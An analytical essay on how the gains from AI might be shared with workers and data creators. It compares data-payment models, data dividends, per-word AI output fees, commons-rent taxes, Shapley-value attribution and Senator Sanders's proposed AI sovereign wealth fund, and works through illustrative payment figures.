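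An illustrator always gets a share $\alpha$ of her own sales, which is 30 percent in the example. Under the payment rule, the two illustrators also split 30 percent of the AI revenue. If $D$ stands for the number of pictures sold, illustrator $j$ receives

$$V_j^{\text{unpaid}} = \alpha D_j P \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_j^{\text{paid}} = \alpha\left(D_j P + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{AI}P_{AI}\right)$$

She stays if this covers her costs, which are $516 for the weaker illustrator and $902 for the stronger one.

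| | Before AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | none | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker illustrator's income after costs | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
| Stronger illustrator's income after costs | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
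| Platform's income | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' gain | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |
| Total | $23,520 | $51,874 | $54,426 |

When the platform doesn't pay for data, the weaker illustrator earns money only from her own sales. At $35.10 she sells 49 pictures, and her 30 percent comes to $516, just enough to keep her on the platform. The platform wants to charge more for her pictures to steer customers toward the AI, because it keeps all of the AI's revenue. But a higher price would drive her away. The AI would then lose quality and the ability to match tastes like hers, and the platform would earn less than it did before it had AI. It therefore has to protect some of her sales to keep her data.

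The payment rule removes that reason. The platform raises the illustrators' price to $62.50, more than anyone would pay for the weaker illustrator's work, so she sells nothing. She still doesn't opt out of training, because that would cost her $7,631, her half of the illustrators' AI money, without bringing back any customers. The AI is no better or cheaper than before, so the fall in her sales comes entirely from the new price of human work.

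Both illustrators earn more under the payment rule, and the total gain is about 5 percent higher because more people get a picture that exactly suits them. Customers lose nearly all of their benefit, because the illustrators charge much more and the price of an AI picture equals its full value to the buyer. The platform loses about $4,000, so in this example it wouldn't pay the illustrators unless the law required it. If their costs were twice as high, it would pay voluntarily, because keeping the weaker one in business through her own sales would be too expensive.

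Better AI widens the gap between unpaid and paid data. Suppose the model improves until every AI picture is worth $70. When data is unpaid, the platform raises the AI price to $70, but the illustrators' price and sales stay the same. When data is paid, all 1,000 customers buy AI pictures. Neither illustrator sells a picture, but each gets $10,500 before costs, and would get more if the AI improved further.

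Luo and colleagues test several changes to the setup. The weaker illustrator can regain some sales if customers have to work hard to get the AI picture they want. In the example, this takes more than about $36 worth of effort for a picture worth $55. Sharing the AI money according to the quality of each illustrator's work moves some of it to the stronger illustrator but does not change prices or sales. If the weaker illustrator's work adds very little to the AI's quality, however, her share might not cover her costs.

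The result depends heavily on creators being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues say this assumption fits best where licenses expire or the platform needs new work. A platform with permanent rights to old pictures has less reason to protect anybody's sales, so the weaker illustrator could lose her customers without getting paid. The model also has only two creators, both nearly indispensable, and one platform that sets every price. In practice, an illustrator might sell through her own website, and a stock-image site has so many contributors that losing one would hardly affect it.

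### From pictures to insurance claims

A claims handler is in a weaker position than either illustrator. The insurance company keeps the recordings if she resigns, so it doesn't need to preserve her job to keep the data. It could record her for a year and then cut her hours without paying her for the recordings. The finding that payment increases displacement therefore mostly doesn't apply to records that already exist, because the company's need for that data never protected her job.

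It carries over better to records the company has yet to collect. Repair costs change and people invent new frauds, so somebody has to keep handling unfamiliar claims. If handlers could refuse to let the company train on records of this work, and the company could not pay a separate fee for permission, it would have to offer them enough work to make staying and cooperating worthwhile. If it could pay a fee, it might keep a few handlers as a source of examples and give the rest of the work to the model. But handlers' records overlap, so a company with 300 handlers might need new records from only ten of them and could let the other 290 go under either rule.

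The platform in the model also sets the price of every picture, while the insurance company has to compete with other employers for staff. That competition protects the handler's pay as long as other employers need people like her, but the protection weakens if they can buy the same AI model. If the law required the company to pay each handler $2,000 a year for her recordings, she might still end up no richer, because the company could give her a smaller raise, much as companies in Jones and Tonetti's model recover data payments through higher prices.

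Whether payments would make up for a lost job depends on how long they last. The illustrators do well because they get a share of AI revenue for as long as the platform uses their work. An hourly fee for being recorded would end when the recording did. To resemble the model, the handler's contract would have to give her a share of what the company earned or saved each time the AI settled a claim, even after she left. Employers would have little reason to offer this once they had the recordings, so handlers would need to bargain beforehand, as the longshoremen did before the new machinery arrived. A law could also give workers a right to this share, provided they couldn't waive it.

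Even a lasting claim would leave some displaced workers with nothing. The insurance company could sell its model to a competitor, which might then lay off handlers who had never contributed a recording.

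## How much could a data dividend pay?

A data dividend is a regular payment to people, justified by the use of their data and funded by the companies that use it. Most versions would pay everyone, because it is hard to work out whose data contributed to what a model learned. A dividend could therefore reach even the claims handlers who never contributed a recording. As a benchmark for the size of the payments, full-time American workers earned a median of about $1,200 a week in 2025, or roughly $62,000 a year.

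### From micropayments to a governor's speech

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed paying people for their data in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* One of his examples was translation software, which learned from sentences that people had translated and then took over some of their work. Lanier wanted each translator to receive a tiny payment whenever the software drew on her sentences.

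In the 2018 article "Should We Treat Data as Labor?", Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and four co-authors, including Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, said that technology companies treated data as capital, a by-product of people's leisure that belonged to whoever collected it. They said that treating data as labor would require companies to pay the people who supplied it, and would give those people a reason to supply better data. Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner made a similar case that year in *Radical Markets* and also proposed unions that could organize users to withhold their data.

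Weyl and his coauthors suggested that a family of four might eventually earn about $20,000 a year this way. Paying that across the United States would cost $1.7 trillion a year, around 5 percent of current GDP. They were projecting a future in which AI had become a large part of the economy, so the figure is a poor guide to what data was worth in 2018.

Companies now pay for data as labor when they need a specialist. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering civil rights attorneys that rate. An attorney who got enough hours could earn the median annual wage in about four weeks. People earn almost nothing from ordinary posts and clicks, because a company can easily do without any one person's. Some scholars object to selling personal data at all. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026)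 argue that it remains part of the person and that the law shouldn't treat it as an ordinary commodity.

The phrase "data dividend" became widely known in February 2019, when Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for one in a speech. He asked his staff to develop a proposal, but the state never adopted one. The payments would have been modest. Facebook's 2018 revenue was about $112 per user in the US and Canada, so even if the company had given away all of it, a Californian would have received roughly that much.

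In 2021 the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and his colleagues examined how such a dividend might work. They suggested starting with a tax based on a company's number of users, as a rough measure of its dependence on data. They wanted the money to go to public goods and thought it best not to calculate a separate payment for each person.

### A tenth of a cent a word

Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, proposed charging for the text AI models generate. Organizations with more than $10 million in annual revenue, and foreign companies of any size, would pay a fee on whatever their AI generated for use in the United States. Every three months, the Department of Commerce would divide the money equally among all American adults, keeping no more than 1 percent for its costs. A company could avoid the fee only by training entirely on private data whose creators had explicitly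 agreed to its use. Companies that paid would get a license to train on public data, so nobody could refuse to have their public data used.

*The AI Dividend*, a companion essay, suggests starting with a fee of $0.001 a word and estimates that this would pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. The fee is much higher than what AI companies charge for text. They charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word, so $0.001 a word is about $750 per million tokens.

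| Model | Price per million output tokens | Fee as a multiple of the price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mid-2023 | $60 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mid-2023 | $2 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | $25 | 30 |
| GPT-5, late 2025 | $10 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, late 2025 | $0.42 | about 1,800 |

A reader pointed out the problem in the comments on Schneier's blog the day the essay appeared there. Raghavan and Schneier had partly anticipated it, arguing that AI would be affordable for most uses even if the fee were 100 times the cost of generating the text, because people write so much more slowly than AI. This is fair for a 200-word email, where the fee would be 20 cents. It is much less convincing for the AI agents companies now use, which write long chains of reasoning and many failed drafts that nobody reads. An agent that generates 200,000 tokens while fixing a software bug would cost $5 at the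 Claude price in the table, plus a $150 fee.

The estimate of a couple of hundred dollars therefore can't be right if it assumes that companies would keep generating text as freely as before. Paying $200 a year to each of about 270 million adults would cost $54 billion. At $0.001 a word, companies would have to generate 72 trillion tokens a year to raise that much. At the 2023 prices in the table, they would have charged between $144 million and $4.3 billion for that text.

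The same fee gives an even less plausible result at current volumes. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, counting both input and output. If only 1 percent of this was output for American users, the fee would raise $117 billion a year from Google alone, or more than $430 per adult. But at $10 per million tokens, a year of that output would sell for less than $1.6 billion. Customers wouldn't pay an extra $117 billion for it. They would ask for shorter answers or run a free model on their own computers, where the words would be very hard to count.

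A fee that customers might tolerate would have to be closer to a sales tax. A 10 percent levy on the same Google output would raise $156 million, or 58 cents per adult. If AI companies together sold $200 billion of services a year in the United States (a round number for illustration), a 10 percent levy would pay each adult $74.

### A tax that companies could avoid

Vincent returned to the subject in June 2026, proposing a tax on what he calls commons rent. Rent here means profit beyond what a company needs to stay in business, and the commons is the public text, code and other data that people have built up together. The starting presumption would be that part of the rent from a powerful and profitable model comes from the commons. The company could reduce its tax bill by proving otherwise.

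An AI company would first have to list its data, showing how it acquired each part and how heavily it used that part in training. It would then run experiments to find which data produced which abilities. For example, it might train a small model without medical journals and see how much worse it was at medicine. Independent auditors would check the results. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the human data used to generate it.

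In Vincent's example, a company earns $10 billion a year in rent, and the law presumes that half came from the commons, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company proves it licensed half of the data that mattered, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent offers the 50 percent only as a starting point and doesn't set a tax rate. Even if the government took the whole $5 billion, each American adult would get about $19 a year.

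A stronger model would face a higher rate unless its developer could account for more of its data. That looks like a tax on improving AI, which most governments would not want. Vincent replies that a company could have the best model in the world and owe almost no tax, provided it had licensed the data. But then there would be almost nothing to distribute, and the money would go to whoever sold the licenses. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* collects public deals, in which the sellers were mostly publishers and platforms. Vincent hopes creators would by then have enough collective power to get paid. If they did not, the tax would have helped build a large licensing market that pays most people nothing.

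### Shares in a model

The Anthropic memo "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers," from the summer of 2021, proposed giving data contributors a stake in the model. It warned that large companies were training AI on many people's work and keeping the profits, while eventually making that work obsolete. According to RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded, the memo predicted that AI companies would become less popular, creators would close off their work, and governments would crack down. The memo's "guaranteed basic capital" was meant to prevent this.

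It isn't clear who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credits it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but a later essay from the same group says the author is unknown and that Amodei, Chris Olah and Andy Jones wrote comments in the margins. Amodei doubted that the arrangement would come about smoothly and mentioned "collective action problems or blunt government action." A company that gave away a fifth of its profits would have less to spend than competitors that trained on the same text for free. According to *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026), Anthropic pledged a twentieth of its stock to a new public-benefit fund in October 2026. The pledge is a gift to the public in general and gives data contributors no claim of their own.

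The memo's plan would pay some people more than others. Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year in profit and contributors together own a fifth of the model, so they share $4 billion a year. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 was, and each token counts equally, someone who wrote a 100,000-word novel would get about $36 a year. Someone who wrote 20,000 words of restaurant reviews would get about $7.

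The payments might not last long, either. Developers replace their models often, and a share in a model that nobody uses is worth nothing. Contributors would need a claim on its successors too, even though each new model learns from a different mix of data.

### Whose data did the work?

Paying by token count gives a page of a medical textbook about as much as a page of spam. Equal shares also ignore quality. Luo and colleagues model a market with two illustrators, where an equal split of the AI money gives the weaker illustrator more income relative to the quality of their work than the stronger one. Dividing the money according to quality reverses this, but someone has to measure each contribution first.

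Economists often turn to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine people adding their data one at a time, and record how much the model's value rises when each person joins. A person's Shapley value is her average contribution over every possible order. With $n$ contributors, the formula in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) is equivalent to

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(V(B_{\pi} \text{ with } i) - V(B_{\pi})\Big)$$

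Here $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ orders in which $n$ people can join, $B_{\pi}$ is the group that joins before person $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the value of a model trained only on a given group's data.

For example, a model that answers questions about beekeeping might be trained on the work of three people. Anna and Ben have each written a guide to managing hives, and the guides cover the same material. Carla has kept records of bee diseases. A model trained on one or both guides is worth $60, and a model trained only on Carla's records is worth $30. A model trained on her records and at least one guide is worth $120, because it can connect diseases with how people manage their hives.

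| Order of joining | Anna adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carla | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Anna, Carla, Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Ben, Anna, Carla | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Ben, Carla, Anna | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Carla, Anna, Ben | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Carla, Ben, Anna | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| Average | $35 | $35 | $50 |

The three averages add up to $120, so the method pays out the model's whole value. It also pays equal contributors equally and gives nothing to anyone whose data never helps. If the company instead paid each person only what it would lose without them, Anna and Ben would both get nothing, because either guide can replace the other.

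People online could exploit this method by posting the same work under several names. If Ben posts his guide again under a second name, the formula counts three people with the same guide. Each gets $22.50, so Ben collects $45 and Anna's payment falls from $35 to $22.50. Raghavan and Schneier give a related reason for paying everybody the same amount. They expect that people paid in proportion to how much they wrote would produce endless drivel or have an AI write it.

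The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Calculating each contributor's value exactly requires the value of a model for every possible group of contributors, and $n$ contributors form $2^n$ groups. Twenty contributors form more than a million groups, and 300 form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* instead estimates the values from 64 random orderings of the contributors. It uses small stand-in models and saves results for reuse. Even so, 1,000 publishers could require up to 64,000 training runs.

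### Pricing data from the training recipe

Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, think companies can skip most of this work because they already have the numbers they need. Before training a large model, a developer runs experiments to predict how much better the model will get with more data. A standard version of the resulting scaling law is

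$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is its size and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the other two became. In an influential 2022 estimate from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, $\beta$ was about 0.28, so doubling the data cut the last term by about 18 percent.

Turning this into money also requires estimating how much more customers will pay for a model that makes fewer errors. If 1 percent more data raises a model's value by 0.2 percent, a common economic rule would credit data with 20 percent of the value. For a model worth $20 billion a year, that would be $4 billion a year to distribute.

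The second number is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines sources. Developers often give good sources a larger share of the mixture than they have of the available text. Suppose news articles make up 2 percent of the text but 8 percent of the mixture, while social media comments make up 40 percent of the text and 20 percent of the mixture. A word of news then counts eight times as much as a word from a comment. News would get $320 million of the pot, and comments would get $800 million. If 100,000 journalists shared the news money, each would receive $3,200 a year, provided their publishers passed it on, while 200 million commenters would get $4 each.

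The method would take far less computation than calculating Shapley values, but it values whole categories of data, so someone would still have to divide the money within each one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes how researchers use small models to estimate the effects of a mixture. In some of their formulas, the benefit of extra data depends on the rest of the mixture, so a source has no single value that holds for every model. If the mixture determined payments, developers would also have a reason to use less of the data that cost more.

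Data owners would also have to trust the developer's figures. According to *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026), AI companies can test the quality of data by training on it, while its owners see only noisy signals of its value. In the litigation over Anthropic's use of books, for example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) lists an internal financial model for valuing tokens from different sources. An author would want the figures before agreeing to a price, but the judge kept them sealed because they could reveal how much each source improved Anthropic's models.

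### Next to a median wage

No current design comes close to replacing the income from a job. Most of the amounts below depend on the round numbers used earlier, so they show the scale of the payments and are not forecasts.

| Design | Assumption | Payment per year | Share of median wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labor | The 2018 projection | $5,000 per person | 8% |
| AI Dividend | The 2023 estimate | $200 per person | 0.3% |
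| 10% levy on AI sales | $200 billion in US sales | $74 per adult | 0.1% |
| Vincent's tax | One company, taxed at 100% | $19 per adult | 0.03% |
| Contributor equity | $4 billion from one model | $36 for a novel | 0.06% |

The last two rows understate what a person could collect in total, because several companies would pay the tax or share their profits. Ten companies like the one in Vincent's example would bring the payment to about $190. Even Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies would start at about $1,000 a person, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). Paying every adult a tenth of the median wage would cost about $1.7 trillion a year.

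The payments would grow if AI took over much more of the economy, which is also when people would need them most. If American spending on AI rose to $5 trillion a year, a 10 percent levy would pay each adult about $1,850. But that growth might not come from data. In the fully automated economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, nearly all income eventually goes to scarce hardware. A government could still tax that income, but it would be harder to justify the payments as compensation for data people had produced in the past.

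### Payments that stop at the border

Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that the training data came from all over the world, while only Americans would receive the dividend. The AI Dividend would give a full share to an American who has never posted online and nothing to a Nigerian journalist whose articles helped train the models. The evidence for their objection has since grown stronger. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) summarizes a court filing in which Anthropic says that training a general-purpose model required collecting nearly everything publicly available.

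Raghavan and Schneier reply that American data is the most valuable for models that Americans use, and that other countries can charge their own fees. The claim about American data is plausible for questions about US tax law, but much weaker for mathematics or computer code. The point about other countries' fees is stronger, because Nigeria could charge for AI output sold to Nigerians even if every developer were in California, just as countries already tax foreign companies' sales. But a poor country whose people spend little on AI would collect little, even if developers had trained their models on a lot of its writing.

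A worldwide dividend would be fairer to contributors than a national one, but it would pay each of them very little. If AI companies had annual worldwide sales of $500 billion, a 10 percent levy divided equally among 8.2 billion people would pay about $6 a year. Vincent finds a global fund morally attractive but thinks national funds, with treaties that send some of the money to international projects, are more realistic.

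### Is it just a tax?

The other common objection is that an equal payment has very little to do with data. Under the AI Dividend, a person who deleted all her accounts would receive as much as a prolific blogger. The legal scholar Matthew Sag makes a similar criticism of proposals for a collecting society modeled on ASCAP. He argues that such a body would operate more like a tax, because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's answer. He also expects most of the money to go to large rights holders that already have deals.

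Raghavan and Schneier compare their plan to Alaska's oil dividend, which pays residents whether or not they have worked on a rig. The comparison explains why equal shares might be fair, but Alaska owns the oil beneath state land, and no government owns the public web. Their better argument is that AI companies need a wide variety of data, ordinary people supply much of it, and tracing each person's contribution would be expensive and invasive. On that view, equal payments are a rough substitute for payments based on contribution, which nobody can calculate.

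Some European proposals accept the rough calculation but would pay only creators. The French AI company Mistral called in 2026 for a European levy to pay for content. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment tied to training, on the grounds that individual licenses can't cover most of the material that models learn from. Paying only creators ties the money more closely to the work, but it would exclude people such as a warehouse worker who was replaced by a robot and never published anything.

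The critics are mostly right about the AI Dividend. It would give people no power to refuse and no share they could sell, and a later Congress could repeal the payment. The data argument still affects who pays, since a company that trained only on data it had permission to use would be exempt, and voters may find it easier to support a payment they feel they have earned. But if the aim is to replace lost wages, equal shares waste most of the money on people who still have jobs. The levy that pays every adult $74 could instead pay 10 million displaced workers $2,000 each, but its supporters could no longer describe it as everyone's share of the data.

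## Would shares in AI companies or in computing power do better?

By the summer of 2026, the best-known American plans for sharing AI's gains proposed giving the public company stock instead of payments for data. Shareholders have a claim on a company's whole profit, so nobody has to work out how much of it came from a novel, a forum post or a faster chip. Their claim also doesn't depend on whether courts consider training fair use. Because a share price includes the profits investors expect far into the future, stock can be worth far more than a levy on this year's sales would raise.

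The federal government had already begun taking stakes in companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including Intel and U.S. Steel. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own plan.

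### Half the stock

U.S. Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would require companies to pay a tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half of the company. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The fund would receive as many new shares of each class as already exist, so founders couldn't outvote it with special shares that carry ten votes each.

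The tax would take half the stock of any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and related hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations, a level that the largest models reached in about 2023. The full rate would apply even to a company with $201 million in receipts. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. By comparison, the telephone company AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

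Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued more stock, even to pay employees, it would owe the fund an equal amount. That would make selling stock an expensive way to raise money. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new stock to build a data center. If the data center adds $X$ billion to the company's value, the fund ends up with half of the larger company, and the new investors get stock worth the $10 billion they paid. The original private owners are left with

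$$\frac{100 + X}{2} - 10$$

They started with $50 billion, so they gain only if $X$ is more than 20, which means the data center has to be worth more than twice what it cost. If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, they would gain as long as the data center was worth more than it cost. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow, which is risky for a business with uncertain profits.

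A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need some private shareholders' support to pass one. Its representatives on company boards could put worker welfare, public safety and several other goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

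This comes closer to a collective right to refuse than any data dividend does. But the commission would have votes only in AI companies, so it could oppose the launch of a new product but couldn't stop an insurance company from replacing its claims handlers with a product already on sale.

### Checking the $1,000

Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. With about 342 million people, the calculation is

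$$\frac{0.05 \times \$7\text{ trillion}}{342\text{ million}} = \frac{\$350\text{ billion}}{342\text{ million}} \approx \$1{,}023$$

The calculation is correct if all the money goes to direct payments. Each person would receive about 1.7 percent of the median full-time wage, and a family of four would receive roughly $4,100. To pay everyone $10,000 a year, the fund would need about $68 trillion of stock, roughly what all public companies in the United States were worth at the end of 2025.

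If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values OpenAI at about $850 billion, so most of the fund's value would probably come from chipmakers and the owners of data centers. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will eventually go to scarce hardware, the public would at least own part of the companies that receive it.

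It is less clear where the cash would come from. Shareholders get cash only when a company pays a dividend or they sell shares. Under the bill, no payout could require the fund to sell its shares. If it never sold any, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund's half to be $350 billion. Companies worth $14 trillion that traded at 25 times their annual profit would earn only $560 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make any profit, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The commission could choose to sell some stock every year, but that would gradually reduce its half of the votes.

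The payments would also fall with share prices. If prices halved, each person would get about $510. If they fell by 78 percent, as the technology-heavy Nasdaq index did between March 2000 and October 2002, each person would get about $225. Half of any such loss would fall on the fund, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear it, not the government. The Treasury wouldn't have paid for the stock, and the bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies. The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that investors would value these companies just as highly after the government took half the votes.

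Some of this risk could be useful to a person who fears losing her job to AI. AI companies will probably be worth most if their products replace a lot of labor, so the payments would tend to be largest when she needed them. This protection fails if AI becomes so cheap that she loses her job to software that earns its maker very little.

### An argument from data without a data right

Sanders justifies public ownership on the grounds that AI was trained on human work. According to the bill's findings, a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people." At the launch, Sanders said that every tweet, email and article people write is part of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the campaign platform of Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, supports Sanders's bill on the grounds that AI "was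 built on our data and our labor." It would also have the public choose a majority of each leading AI company's board.

The Sanders bill wouldn't give anyone a right over data. A novelist couldn't refuse to let a company train on her books, and any payment she received from the fund wouldn't depend on what she wrote. The tax only loosely follows the argument about data. It would take half of a chipmaker that had never trained a model on anyone's writing, and a developer that had licensed every word would owe the same share as one that had used pirated books. Vincent's proposed tax on commons rent, by contrast, would fall as a company licensed more of its data. The data argument gives voters a reason to feel entitled to a share under Sanders's plan, but the amount they get would depend on the value of the companies.

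### Smaller stakes that companies offer

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to American households. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, arguing that as labor loses value, wealth will mostly go to people who "own the robots." OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its proposals as early and exploratory.

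OpenAI later suggested giving the government 5 percent of its stock and having other AI companies do the same. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join.

President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes but prefers voluntary deals to Sanders's tax. Stan points out that no legal mechanism exists for giving the shares to the public. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, says a president can't create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order. Schena says the income from the government's existing stakes has no specified purpose, and no current rule would direct it to people who lose work.

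The size of the stake matters a lot. The table applies Sanders's 5 percent payout to each plan, though the voluntary plans don't promise a payout.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies Sanders would tax | $7 trillion | $1,023 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $102 |
| 2% of one company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $6 |

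Axios mentions the option of putting shares in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Anthropic has suggested a similar plan, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts." These plans would give people their own shares, whereas Sanders's fund would own the stock on everyone's behalf. RadicalxChange prefers a collective fund because Russians who received shares in state companies in the 1990s soon lost them to well-connected buyers.

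### What voters support

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, found that 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the public. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but still 59 percent. Naming Sanders in the question put to another group of respondents reduced support to 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans.

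These numbers are high for such a drastic proposal, but they may be fragile. In February 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) found that 36 percent favored a federal sovereign wealth fund and 37 percent opposed one. Only 10 percent could correctly explain what one was. That question didn't mention AI, so the gap between the polls may reflect dislike of AI companies more than enthusiasm for public investment funds. Stanciuc (2026) also warns in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that the wording of the June question could have affected the result.

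In July, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose from seven policies. Taxing AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend was the most popular, chosen by 39.9 percent. That suggests many voters want a payment and may not mind whether it comes from stock or a tax.

Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Like the NO FAKES Act, it will expire when the current Congress ends unless it passes before then.

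### Alaska's record

Alaska has put some of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena puts the fund at $91 billion and the 2026 dividend at $1,200. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect of the dividend on overall employment, although somewhat more people worked part-time.

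The Alaska Permanent Fund holds about $123,000 per resident, six times as much as Sanders's fund would hold per American, yet it pays each person about the same as Sanders's fund would. Most of the money Alaska takes from the fund now goes to the state's general budget. If the state takes 5 percent of the fund's value in a year, only about a sixth goes to dividends. If Congress divided the money from Sanders's fund the same way, each American would get around $170 a year.

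In 2016, when oil prices were low, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the state's dividend, which cut each payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022. One current and two former state senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needed the legislature's approval every year, like other spending. Payments from Sanders's fund would need congressional approval too. RadicalxChange argues that a stake in AI would be harder to take away than a benefit. That is probably true of the shares, but not necessarily of the payments, since Alaska cut its dividend while keeping its fund.

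DeHaven adds that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take stock from private owners. Alaska and Norway also used their oil money to buy a wide range of other investments, so their citizens would depend less on oil. Norway's fund now holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. Sanders's fund would concentrate the public's money in one industry. Selling some AI stock to buy other investments would make the payments steadier, but the public would lose shareholder votes and some of its protection against job losses from AI.

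### Investment, offshoring and the state as owner

Critics have a strong case that the tax would discourage investment. It would make new stock an expensive way to raise money. Investors might also fear that a Congress willing to take half a company once would do it again, perhaps in another industry. Sanders could reply that AI companies have been so profitable for early backers that investors would still put money in for half the gain. That may be true of the most promising projects, but not of ones that were barely worth funding before the tax.

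Some analysts also expect the bill to push AI companies abroad, according to The Center Square. Moving would be difficult for existing companies. If a foreign company bought an American AI company, the bill would generally treat the buyer as American when the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. The same would apply if the buyer's managers mainly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. There is an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country. The risk is greater with new companies, because the United States would have much more trouble collecting stock from one founded in London or Toronto.

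A government that owns AI stock also has a financial reason to regulate AI companies lightly. OpenAI proposed its 5 percent stake days after Washington had delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a $60 billion stake, equal to 2 percent of a $3 trillion company. If a safety delay lowered the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6 billion on paper. If every company in Sanders's fund lost a tenth of its value, the fund would lose $700 billion and every household's next check would shrink.

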